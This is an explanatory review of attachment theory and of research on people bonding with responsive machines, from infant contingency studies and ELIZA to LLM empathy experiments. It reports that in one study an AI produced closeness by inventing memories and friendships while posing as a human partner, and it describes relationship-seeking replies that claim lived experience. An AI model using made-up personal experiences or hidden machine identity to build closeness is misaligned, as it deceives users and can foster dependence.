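# Attachment to Responsive Machines and the Design of AI Assistants

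## Attachment, responsiveness and one-sided relationships

Some people grow fond of machines that talk back to them, and some come to rely on them for comfort. Most of these machines are chatbots, programs that write a new reply to whatever a person types or says. The two main kinds are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies build for ongoing emotional or social conversation, and general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies sell for many tasks. Some people also use the assistants for emotional support. Designers of both kinds can make replies warmer or cooler. Whether they should make replies less warm for users who might come to harm depends on how these bonds work.

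Psychologists had theories of emotional bonds long before software could hold a conversation. Most of these theories concern ties between people, especially between small children and their caregivers, so applying them to a chatbot takes some care.

### The attachment system

John Bowlby (1907–1990), a British psychoanalyst, wanted to explain why infants cry, cling and search so intensely when they lose sight of their parents. Other psychoanalysts of the time saw this behaviour as an immature defence against emotional pain. Bowlby pointed out that the young of many other mammals do the same. He argued that because human infants cannot feed or protect themselves, those who kept an adult close were more likely to survive. He thought natural selection had produced a motivational system that regulates closeness to a protector, and he called it the attachment behavioural system.

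The University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research* describes the attachment system as a control loop, somewhat like a thermostat. The child monitors whether the attachment figure, or protector, is nearby, accessible and attentive. While this seems to be so, the child feels secure, plays and explores. When it doesn't, the child grows anxious and looks around, then calls out or follows, until it regains enough closeness or, in a long separation, wears itself out. Under threat or strain, the child tolerates less distance. Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant—Mother Attachment*, observed that a baby may enjoy several familiar adults but tends to show a clear preference among them when ill, tired or under stress.

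Ten years later, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy*, Ainsworth set out definitions that researchers still use. She defined an affectional bond as a fairly long-lasting tie to a partner who matters as a unique, irreplaceable individual. A person with such a bond wants to stay close to the partner, is distressed by unexplained separation, is glad at reunion and would grieve at a permanent loss. An attachment is a type of affectional bond in which the person also gets security and comfort from the partner, and with that security can leave and get on with other things. Because some attachments are insecure, Ainsworth also counted bonds in which the person seeks a closeness that would bring comfort but may not get it.

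An attachment bond is a lasting tie to a particular figure, with four markers. The person stays close to the figure, is distressed by separation, turns to the figure for comfort (a "safe haven"), and draws confidence from the figure to act elsewhere (a "secure base").

A strong bond is not always an attachment. A mother may be devoted to her baby, but she does not normally look to the baby for security, as attachment requires. Ainsworth attributed the mother's side of the bond to the caregiving system, the set of motives that leads a person to protect and comfort someone who appears to be in need. A machine that seemed lonely or hurt would activate this system, either instead of attachment or as well as it.

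Ainsworth also held that a bond, unlike a relationship, belongs to an individual rather than a pair, so it can be one-sided. She was writing about living partners, however, and researchers dispute whether bonds with AI meet the strict definition.

### What a sensitive caregiver does

To find out why some infants trust their attachment figure to be there and others do not, Ainsworth studied how mothers behaved at home in a group of Baltimore families. *Maternal Sensitivity Scales*, a rating guide she revised in 1969, divides a mother's sensitivity into four components: noticing the baby's signals, interpreting them accurately, responding appropriately and doing so promptly. A mother who wants some peace, for instance, may misinterpret a fussy bid for attention as tiredness and put the baby to bed.

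Promptness matters because a baby cannot connect a response with its own signal if the response comes too late, however fitting it is. Ainsworth assumed that babies benefit from finding out that they can affect the people around them. Promptness matters for the same reason well beyond infancy. A response is called contingent when its timing and content depend on what the other party has just done.

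A mother at the top of Ainsworth's nine-point sensitivity scale is "exquisitely attuned" to her baby, but she does not do everything the baby wants. Ainsworth thought that from about the second year, the best response is often a compromise between what the child seems to want and what will make the child secure and competent in the long run. The mother acknowledges the child's wish but may tactfully refuse it, so sensitivity in this original sense is different from agreeableness.

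To measure the result, Ainsworth and her students devised the "strange situation", a laboratory procedure in which one-year-olds are briefly separated from a parent and then reunited. According to the University of Illinois overview, about 60% of children are secure, meaning they are upset when the parent leaves and easily comforted when the parent returns. Up to 20% are anxious-resistant. They are extremely distressed and hard to soothe, and they want comfort while also resisting it. Roughly another 20% are avoidant, showing little distress and avoiding the parent at reunion. Ainsworth reported that in the Baltimore families, the mothers of secure babies had been more responsive to their signals throughout the first year. She concluded that such babies build an inner "working model" of the mother as generally accessible and responsive, and that their security lies in this expectation.

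Later research supports the link but suggests it is weaker. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024), a meta-analysis of 22,914 child–caregiver pairs, found a correlation of .25 between sensitivity and secure attachment. Differences in sensitivity would then account for about 6% of the differences in security. The *Annual Research Review*, which combined 17 earlier meta-analyses, also found .25, though it may well rest on many of the same studies. One possible explanation, from an editor's note to the *Maternal Sensitivity Scales*, is that ten or fifteen minutes of watching a mother and baby is too little. According to the note, studies that copy Ainsworth's many hours of observation do find the large correlations she reported. Causation is also uncertain, since Ainsworth cited two studies suggesting that anxious-resistant babies may have been harder to care for from birth.

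### Anxiety and avoidance in adults

Bowlby believed that attachment operates throughout life, but researchers began to study it seriously in adults only in the 1980s. In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver argued that romantic love draws on the same system as an infant's tie to a parent. They gave adults three short self-descriptions and asked which fitted best. The proportions were similar to those found in infants. About 60% chose the secure description, and the rest split about equally between one describing discomfort with closeness and one describing worry that a partner did not really love them.

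Eleven years later, Kelly Brennan and colleagues collected many statements about relationships and examined which answers went together. They found two dimensions, and most researchers now score people on both instead of sorting them into types. Attachment anxiety is worry about being rejected or abandoned. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness, including reluctance to rely on or confide in others. A typical secure adult scores low on both.

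The dimensions correspond to differences in behaviour. The University of Illinois overview describes a study of couples at an airport, in which partners about to separate showed more attachment behaviour than couples travelling together. Highly avoidant people showed much less of it than others, but avoidant people can still react emotionally. When researchers asked adults to talk about losing their partner, those high in avoidance and low in anxiety had skin-conductance readings as high as anyone's. Unlike the others, they could damp the reaction when told to.

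These scores are less fixed than popular accounts of "attachment styles" suggest. People's security with a parent correlates only at about .20 to .50 with their security with a romantic partner. A study that assessed infants in the strange situation, then assessed their adult relationships 20 years later, found a correlation of .17. A person's score therefore describes how they currently approach close relationships, but is a weak guide to how they will approach any particular one.

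Adults also have attachment figures outside the family and the couple, including people who provide them with a professional service. Ainsworth listed mentors, clergy and therapists, and Bowlby thought a therapist should serve as a secure base from which patients could re-examine their lives. When therapy ends, the active relationship usually ends too, but the patient may keep a mental picture of it, so the attachment can outlast the service.

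### How disclosure and response produce closeness

Attachment theory explains why people turn to particular figures. A different model, which Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988, explains how two people become close by talking. It runs as follows:

1. One person discloses something personal: a fact, a thought or, with more effect, a feeling.
2. The partner replies, in words or by expression and gesture.
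3. The first person interprets the reply. Does this partner understand me, value me and care about me?
4. If the answer seems to be yes, the first person feels closer and becomes readier to disclose more, and the cycle starts again.

Over many such exchanges the person forms a general sense of how intimate the relationship is.

*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the model with diaries. In the first study, 69 American students filled in a short form after every interaction of ten minutes or more for a week, producing records of 1,494 conversations between two people. They rated how much they and their partner had disclosed, how accepted they had felt and how much intimacy they had experienced. A second study ran for two weeks with fuller measures. Intimacy rose with both people's disclosure, and feeling that the partner was responsive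 explained part of the effect. Disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts did. However, all the ratings came from one person in each conversation, including those of the partner's disclosure. Students who already felt close to someone may also have judged that person's replies more kindly.

Reis and Shaver thought the third step, the discloser's interpretation, mattered more for intimacy than the disclosure itself or the partner's actual response. This interpretation is called perceived responsiveness, a person's sense that a partner understands, values and cares for them. The review *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) likewise defines it by what the discloser believes. In *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, Reis (2007) explained that perception matters because people have no direct access to a partner's thoughts and have to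 infer them. He cited studies in which the belief that support was available predicted well-being better than objective measures of the support people received. Conversely, insecure people may overlook or dismiss real warmth.

In the model, then, the discloser only needs to see the partner's reply as understanding, whether or not the partner actually understands. The partner's conduct still matters because, as Reis stressed, actual support helps create the perception of support. In a study of married couples that he described, one spouse's regard for the other was associated with the other's happiness, but only to the extent that the other felt it. Reis also cited evidence that most people are "tolerably" accurate about how other people feel towards them, though the model itself does not guarantee this accuracy.

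### Ties to figures who cannot answer

People also form ties where there is no exchange. In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences came to feel acquainted with performers. The encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters* quotes their phrase for this, a "seeming face-to-face relationship" between viewers and hosts. Horton and Wohl worked from observation of broadcasts and ran no experiments. Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, the momentary illusion of contact during a programme, from the parasocial relationship, which persists between programmes. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a media figure or character who does not know the person.

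AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a short reference article, describes a viewer who has followed the same news anchor for years. The viewer talks back to the screen, misses the anchor on days off and trusts the anchor's account of events over a stranger's. When the anchor retires, the viewer may grieve. The communication researcher Jonathan Cohen studied such losses as parasocial break-up, a term that covers the end of a series or the departure of a favourite character.

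As with the anchor, a user can feel far more for a chatbot than there is evidence of it feeling in return. The main difference is that the chatbot answers. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, add that it can adapt to the individual user and remember earlier conversations, and they conclude that a purely one-sided model cannot fully explain what users experience. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, still classify attachment to AI as parasocial, but as a special type that is one-way yet involves direct interaction. On either view, every chatbot message supplies the contingent response that a broadcast lacks. Such response is central to Ainsworth's account of sensitivity and necessary at the second step of the Reis and Shaver model.

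People also form attachment-like ties to objects. Lucas Keefer and colleagues argued in 2012 that people rely on their belongings partly to compensate when they come to doubt that they can depend on those close to them. On this account, constant availability has value even without a response, since a favourite possession is always there but can't understand its owner.

### Attunement cues

An attunement cue is any part of a reply that signals attention to the user's state, such as naming a feeling, matching tone or recalling an earlier worry. If a user writes, "The interview was a disaster. I just froze," an assistant could answer, "You can send a short email tomorrow with the answer you meant to give." That reply is contingent because it responds to what the user just wrote, but it contains almost no attunement cues. It may still be more useful than a reply with many of them.

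The assistant could also answer, "Oh no. Freezing like that is a horrible feeling, and you were already dreading this one on Monday. Shall we go over it, or leave it for tonight?" Here it matches the user's tone, names a feeling, and recalls the user's worry from Monday. It ends by asking what the user can face at the moment.

If the assistant added, "I get nervous before big days too, and I've been thinking about you," it would be showing relationship-seeking behaviour. An AI does this when it acts like a would-be friend through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and expressed interest in the user. This behaviour overlaps with responsiveness, since a question about someone's day can be both. But an assistant can acknowledge that a user is upset without pretending to have a life of its own, so a designer could remove relationship-seeking behaviour and keep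 responsiveness.

### Liking, use, attachment and dependence

Everyday talk about being "hooked on" or "in love with" a chatbot conflates several conditions that can occur separately. Liking is a favourable feeling, which people have towards many products. Frequent use is measured in hours or messages, and a programmer may consult an assistant fifty times a day without feeling anything for it. Companionship concerns the quality of the time someone spends with the AI. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from the bond, their term for the way an AI becomes psychologically significant to its user. A person might enjoy the company of whichever chatbot is open without forming a bond with any of them.

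Attachment is to a particular figure. Ainsworth (1969), in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*, contrasted it with dependency, in which a person wants help, attention or approval no matter who gives it. This contrast suggests a rough test. If a chatbot were replaced overnight with an equally capable and kind one, a user who depended on the service would carry on much as before, while a user attached to the old chatbot would miss it.

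Emotional dependence on an AI means relying on it to manage feelings so much that the person has less control over their use of it or it crowds out other parts of their life. This is narrower than Ainsworth's "dependency", which is normal in small children. A strong attachment does not imply emotional dependence. Ainsworth reported that babies who responded well to close contact with their mothers also tended to accept being put down and to move off into independent play, and she concluded that secure attachment helps self-reliance. This is consistent with the secure-base marker of attachment, since a secure base makes it easier to go elsewhere.

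Addiction is a clinical term for a pattern of behaviour marked by craving, failed attempts to cut down, and continued use in spite of harm. It doesn't require a bond with anyone, since people can become addicted to gambling machines. Displacement occurs when someone gives an AI time or confidences they would otherwise have shared with people. It can happen without dependence or addiction, for example when someone who used to ring a sister after a bad day now opens an app.

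An at-risk user is a person for whom the bond is more likely than average to end in dependence or harm. Many at-risk users may come to no harm.

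## Why people bond with machines that merely respond to them

Reis and Shaver held that closeness depends on feeling understood. If so, a machine with no understanding could produce closeness, provided that people take its output as a reply. Researchers have tested how little this requires, using devices as simple as a baby's mobile and a furry box that beeped.

### Infants and objects that respond

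John S. Watson, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, reported in 1972 that babies smiled at an overhead mobile they could control by moving. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, liken the babies' emotional reactions to the way infants usually respond to people. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, cite experiments in which infants of two and three months were sensitive to links between their own kicks, sucking or sounds and a light, a tone or a moving mobile.

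Watson suggested that from about four months babies prefer things that respond to them often but not every time, and that this preference steers them towards people. A mirror image follows a baby's movements perfectly, whereas a parent misses some signals and responds late to others. But babies who smile at a mobile they can move could also simply be enjoying making something happen.

*Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* describes a severely delayed eight-month-old girl who learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pressure-sensitive pillow. As she learned, she began to smile at the mobile and at her mother, both for the first time. The study had one child and no comparison, so nobody can tell whether control over the mobile caused the change.

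Gaze-following is a more specific sign than smiling, because an infant who turns to see what someone else is looking at seems to treat that person as able to direct attention. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, sat 83 one-year-olds opposite either a friendly stranger or a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others. For a minute, it responded to one group of infants by beeping when they made a sound and flashing a light when they moved. Each infant in a comparison group got as much beeping and flashing as an infant in the responsive group, but it was unrelated to what the infant did. Then the object turned 45 degrees to one side.

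The researchers counted looks in the direction of the turn and subtracted looks the other way, so a score of zero meant chance. Infants scored 1.62 with the stranger, 1.54 with the responsive object that had a face, 1.35 with the responsive object that had no face, and 1.18 with the unresponsive object that had a face. They did not follow the turn only when the object had neither a face nor responsiveness, where their score of −0.46 was not reliably different from zero. Having both features worked no better than having one.

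Before each session, however, an assistant greeted the object and waved goodbye to it as the infant watched. The responsive object beeped and flashed in return, while the unresponsive one did nothing. Infants in the responsive group therefore received responses themselves and watched an adult receive them in what looked like a conversation.

Beier and Carey examined how infants interpret responses that they only watch. Infants aged 12 and 13 months saw a man interact for a minute with a similar faceless object, which beeped and flashed at the same points in every version. When he chatted to it and smiled, the infants later followed its turns. They did so less consistently when he played a clapping game with it. They did not follow its turns when he knocked two sticks together with a blank expression, even if he watched the object intently throughout.

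Adults showed the same pattern. Beier and Carey asked them why the object had turned. After the conversation, 11 of 19 used words such as "looking" or "wanting", compared with 2 of 17 after the stick-clapping. When the man talked and the object stayed silent, 6 of 20 used such words, so his friendly manner was not enough without a response.

An onlooker, then, needs to see the response occur in something like a social exchange. Beier and Carey think a different mechanism may operate when an object responds to one's own behaviour, because infants in other studies followed animated figures that had responded to behaviour no more social than a leg kick or a glance. A chatbot responds to the user's own behaviour and does so in conversation, so both lines of evidence suggest that the user would react socially.

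### Toddlers and robots

Infants in these experiments met the object for only a few minutes. In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) followed a class of children aged 18 to 24 months for five months. They put QRIO, a Japanese humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall, in one of three play spaces at a university nursery in San Diego. It was there for 45 sessions of about 50 minutes each, and the children could come and go. A human operator sent it a brief suggestion, such as a direction to walk in, roughly every two minutes.

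Student raters who did not know the purpose of the study watched videos of 15 randomly chosen sessions and turned a dial to rate how good the interaction looked. Their scores rose over the first 27 sessions, when the robot used its full range of behaviour. They fell steeply over the next 15 sessions, when the researchers made the robot predictable, and recovered in the last three, when the researchers restored the full range.

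In the first ten sessions, QRIO had plenty of skills but did not seem responsive. The operator tried making it wave at a child, but the child had gone by the time the arm went up. From session 11, the researchers made the robot giggle as soon as someone touched its head. Children could now see that they had an effect on it, and they used the touch to start interactions for the rest of the study. The wave may have been just as friendly, but it lacked the promptness that Ainsworth stressed.

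Tanaka and colleagues call the effect of this rule a breakthrough. Touches to the robot's head, face, trunk and legs peaked at about session 16, soon after the researchers introduced it. But the study had no comparison class with a robot that never giggled, and the children were getting used to QRIO throughout this period, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

In the first six of the 15 poor sessions, QRIO danced to the same song 20 times in a row, and the scores dropped within minutes. It followed fixed choreography in three of those sessions and responded to motion picked up by its cameras in the other three, but this made no reliable difference. The children seem to have tired of repetition even when the robot was partly responding to them, so the 15 sessions were not a test of what happens when a robot stops responding.

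Over the five months, the children came to handle QRIO more like a classmate. They increasingly touched its arms and hands, where toddlers usually touch each other on purpose, and by the last session they touched it in almost exactly the same pattern as they touched each other. When its battery ran low and it lay down, some put a blanket over it and said "night-night". They often handled a similar-looking lifeless toy robot roughly but never QRIO, although their teachers had taught them to be careful with QRIO. A teddy bear the children had often hugged in earlier observations got no hugs while QRIO was there.

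Responsiveness can also put children off at first. Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2009), in *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the "Uncanny Valley"*, introduced 16 children aged two and three to Keepon, a silicone robot 12 centimetres tall. For eight of them, an operator made Keepon respond, for example by looking at a toy the child held out or bobbing when the child touched it. The other eight saw a replay of movements Keepon had made for a child in the first group.

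Overall, the two groups looked at Keepon for similar lengths of time. But in the first 100 seconds, children with the responsive robot tended to stay near their mothers, while those with the replay moved around more freely. Later, the replay group looked at Keepon less and less, but the responsive group did not. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that humanlike reactions from something so unlike a human made the children uneasy. In attachment terms, the children used their mothers as a safe haven from the robot. The early difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with eight children in each group, the finding needs to be replicated.

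### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The best-known adult case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. People now call it the first chatbot, but according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. Users typed to it at a terminal, and its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mainly reflects patients' words back to them, a role that needs almost no knowledge of the world.

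ELIZA worked by matching patterns. Suppose a user typed, "I am worried about my exam."

1. The program scanned the sentence for keywords on its list and chose the one with the highest rank, here the "I" of "I am".
2. It split the sentence around those words and kept the rest: "worried about my exam".
3. It swapped first-person and second-person words, so that "my" became "your".
4. It put the result into a ready-made frame and printed, "How long have you been worried about your exam?"

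A user who typed "I am a Tuesday" could have received "How long have you been a Tuesday?" Weizenbaum pointed out in 1966 that the rule worked "independently of the meaning" of the words it moved, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to one of the user's earlier remarks, which is a crude attunement cue.

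Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA's role as a therapist helped speakers keep their "sense of being heard and understood", but their reactions still surprised him. His secretary, trying the program for the first time, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to see human qualities such as understanding in a program became known as the ELIZA effect.

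This is weak evidence, because Weizenbaum told anecdotes and did not count how many users reacted this way. His secretary may have thought that ELIZA understood her, or she may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. Still, her request suggests that she was willing to tell it something personal.

Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought the program exploited habits of ordinary conversation. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs his view from his papers. In conversation, people assume that the other party is competent until shown otherwise, and they look for a way each remark follows from the last. Garfinkel did not think users were deluded when they did the same with ELIZA. In his view, the program did so little to keep the conversation coherent that users did more, and the extra effort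 left them more invested in it. They might stop treating ELIZA as competent after several failed attempts to make sense of its replies.

### Random answers taken as advice

Garfinkel had reasons for this view that predated ELIZA. His 1959 paper *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* describes an experiment with ten undergraduates who thought they were trying out an alternative to psychotherapy. Each student explained a personal problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded a comment in private. Half the answers were yes and half were no, in an order the experimenter had set beforehand from a table of random numbers.

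All ten students completed the exchange easily, and they typically heard the answers as advice about their problem. One, who was Jewish, asked whether he should keep dating a girl who was not, given his father's unspoken disapproval. The counsellor first answered no, but later answered that he should continue even if his father gave permission only reluctantly. The student was surprised, and supposed that the counsellor did not know what his father was like. At the end he said the answers "had a lot of meaning to me" and that the counsellor had thought carefully about the situation.

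Another student was struggling in physics. The counsellor answered that he could improve his study habits and get his degree, a few questions later that he could do neither, and then that he should leave university. The student treated the later answers as the counsellor's considered view and concluded that it was "rather foolish" to go on working for a degree.

Each of these answers came after a question and a standard pause, but its content did not depend on the question. The students supplied the connection. However, Garfinkel had no comparison group, and the students believed that a person was answering, which can change how people respond. The experiment is better evidence of how much sense people can find in meaningless replies than of how they feel towards a machine. The physics student's case also suggests that a reply can influence a serious decision even when no one has thought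 about the question.

### A robot that listened

In *What robots can teach us about intimacy* (2016), Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues tested whether people could take comfort and confidence from a responsive machine. The team included Harry Reis, co-author of the intimacy model. Their robot, Travis, was 28 centimetres tall and vaguely animal-like, with no face, and its replies appeared one sentence at a time on a tablet. The researchers told students that they were testing a program that understood speech, but a hidden operator watched by camera, controlled the robot's movements and chose its replies from prepared phrases, adjusting them slightly if necessary to fit the student's story.

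In the first study, 102 Israeli undergraduates described a current problem to Travis in three parts. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of the robot. The responsive Travis kept facing the student, swayed gently, nodded, and after each part displayed a line such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time." The unresponsive Travis stayed still and only asked the student to continue.

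In the second study, 74 single students told Travis about a dating experience that had made them feel attractive. The responsive version now displayed lines such as "Wow, that's really great!" Each student then spent two minutes on camera introducing themselves to potential partners, a task meant to be mildly stressful, and afterwards rated how attractive they would seem as a partner.

The table gives the responsive robot's advantage as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

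| Measure | Study 1: a problem | Study 2: a good date |
|---|---|---|
| Robot seemed responsive | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| Robot seemed sociable | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Robot seemed competent | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot seemed attractive | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.36 (not significant) |
| Approach behaviour | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Wish for its company when alone or under stress | 0.41 | not measured |
| Rating of oneself as a partner | not measured | 0.59 |

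The result for approach behaviour is the most convincing because it does not rely on students' self-reports. Judges watched videos of the students and scored signs such as leaning in, smiling and eye contact. For the first study, Birnbaum and colleagues specify that the judges did not know which version of the robot each student had met.

The wish for company was much weaker. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.20 with the responsive robot and 1.79 with the other, so even the first group wanted Travis around only a little. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.80, so the true effect could be close to zero. The question was also about a hypothetical situation, such as a dental treatment or a difficult test.

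Students who had met the responsive robot rated themselves higher as partners than those who had met the unresponsive one, at 3.50 against 3.06 out of 5. In a statistical analysis, perceived responsiveness accounted for this difference, as Reis and Shaver's model predicts. But every student met one robot or the other before going on camera, so the responsive Travis may have raised students' confidence, or the unresponsive one may have lowered it by ignoring a happy story.

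The responsive robot moved and displayed kind words, while the other stayed still and displayed only a bare prompt. Both displayed something after the student finished each part, so both were contingent to some degree. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of adding movement and warm words to a bare prompt. Because a person chose Travis's phrases, its replies also drew on some human understanding of the conversation, which ELIZA's did not.

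### A social response is not yet a bond

The experiments give good evidence that people respond socially to machines with little or no understanding, but they do not establish that people form lasting bonds with such machines. Birnbaum and colleagues suggest that a robot can act as a safe haven and a secure base, but each student in their study met Travis only once, for half an hour. One visit cannot show whether a student would have missed Travis, or would have cared if the researchers had replaced it with another robot that used the same phrases. Birnbaum and colleagues call for research on longer relationships.

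Toddlers in San Diego had five months with the robot QRIO, and Tanaka and colleagues describe long-term bonding. The children clearly preferred QRIO to a toy that looked like it, and early on some cried when it fell over. They also put it to bed and helped it up, but these are signs of the caregiving system, not of attachment. The researchers did not report whether a frightened child went to QRIO, or whether the children were upset when the study ended and the robot left. Long-term studies of young children with robots are scarce. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of 29 studies with infants and toddlers, found only one.

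## How warm replies create closeness, and what users' beliefs change

A hidden operator chose the robot Travis's words, but today's chatbots generate their own. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and they can tailor a warm reply to almost anything a user types. Readers tend to like these replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews comparing AI-written replies with human ones. The AI-written replies were rated more empathic in all 19 comparisons in one review and in 13 of 15 studies in the other.

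### What a warm reply contains

Gueorguieva and colleagues took 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support and collected replies from three language models and from human writers with a background in psychology. Annotators then marked which of ten tactics each phrase used, such as paraphrasing the post, validating a feeling or giving advice.

Nearly every model reply paraphrased the post, and at least 90% validated the poster's feelings. About 90% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones followed the same order, starting with paraphrase and validation, sometimes with a line of sympathy or encouragement, and then moving on to advice and information. For example, a model might tell someone whose friend had stopped answering messages that the silence must be confusing, that anyone would feel hurt by it, and that one short message could clear things up.

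Such a reply covers every part of perceived responsiveness. Paraphrase suggests that the writer has understood, validation that the writer takes the feeling seriously, and sympathy that the writer cares. If Reis and Shaver's model is right, a user who reads the reply this way will feel closer and disclose more. But Gueorguieva and colleagues measured ratings of empathy, not closeness, and did not test which tactics raised them.

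The models never claimed to have been through something similar. The psychology-trained writers claimed this in 17% of their replies, and Reddit users, in a second sample, did in 68%. An AI can therefore get high ratings for empathy without making up personal experiences.

### Understanding, and beliefs about it

The claim that closeness arises regardless of understanding conflates three questions: whether the machine understands, whether the user believes it does, and whether the user believes a human is speaking. The answers can differ. For example, a user may know she is typing to software and still think it understands her, or she may believe a person is typing but doubt that the person is paying attention.

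Researchers can change whether participants believe a human is speaking by labeling the same words as coming from a person or a machine. They can also prepare the replies before the conversation begins, so that none of them can reflect an understanding of what the participant says.

### Partners who had read nothing

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) report two double-blind randomised studies with 492 university students. They used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of questions and read each other's answers. Some students got eight small-talk questions, and others got eight "deep-talk" questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory.

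Six people had each written a set of answers for the partner role earlier in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written another six sets after being told to invent six typical students and answer as they would. The students thought the exchange was live, and the software added pauses to make it seem so. Before and after the questions, students rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

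The table shows average closeness afterwards. The figures in the last row are approximate and calculated from the group averages that Kleinert and colleagues report.

| What students believed | Topic | AI-written answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is a person | Small talk | 3.82 | 4.33 |
| Partner is a person | Deep talk | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Partner is an AI | Deep talk | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

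Closeness rose by about one point in every group. This is the most direct evidence on whether understanding matters, because no partner, human or machine, had read what the student wrote. However, no group answered the questions without a partner, so some of the rise may have come from spending 15 minutes answering them.

Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would create more closeness than the AI, especially in deep talk. When students thought their partner was human, the AI created more closeness in deep talk, while the small-talk difference was not statistically significant. The likely reason is that the AI disclosed more about itself. Its answers scored 38.0, against 32.3 for the human ones, on a measure that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life, and students felt somewhat closer to partners who scored higher. The AI's advantage seems to have depended on memories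 and friendships it made up, so the result is little evidence about an assistant that validates feelings without pretending to have life experiences.

The second study used only deep talk and compared students who thought their partner was a person with students who thought it was an AI. Closeness averaged 4.17 in the first group and 3.72 in the second, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Kleinert and colleagues conclude that AI creates more closeness than people do only when it is labeled as human. The averages fit this conclusion, but the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (*p* = 0.155). The advantage may have vanished under the AI label, or the study may have been too small to tell.

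The label seems to have affected students' initial closeness more than how much it grew. Closeness rose by 1.21 points when students believed their partner was human and by 1.03 when they believed it was an AI. More than half of the final gap existed before the main questions began. Students also wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, averaging 182 words rather than 198. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that they were less motivated. Students who wrote less also felt less close, though either could have caused the other.

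### What the label takes away

Other experiments find a similar penalty for the AI label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected, without being prompted, that the "human" had used AI.

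The penalty for an AI label appears to be smaller for understanding than for shared feeling. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), raters scored AI-written texts higher than human-written ones on cognitive empathy, the grasp of what someone thinks and feels, regardless of the label. Human-written texts scored 3.58 on this measure under a human label and 3.54 under an AI label. Their scores for emotional empathy, or sharing the feeling, fell slightly more, from 3.46 to 3.31. This may be because readers can check a paraphrase against the original story but have to take shared feeling on trust.

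In practice, the better wording of AI replies may offset the disadvantage of being labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which accurately labeled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard and understood.

Telling people that a chatbot is human can affect how they respond to it, even when they doubt the claim. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, though most suspected that both were chatbots. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and with so few participants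 the results are only suggestive.

### Believing in a mind

Users who know they are talking to a machine still differ in what they think it can do. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all called this empathy a programmed simulation, and most denied that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them. Yet they thought the chatbot understood them when it remembered details, worked through their situation in depth or recognised a feeling they had not stated. One said you can "fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because doing so is comforting.

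These users felt understood but did not think anyone cared, which is only part of what Reis and Shaver described. Feeling understood was enough for them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. Because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy, the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common this attitude is.

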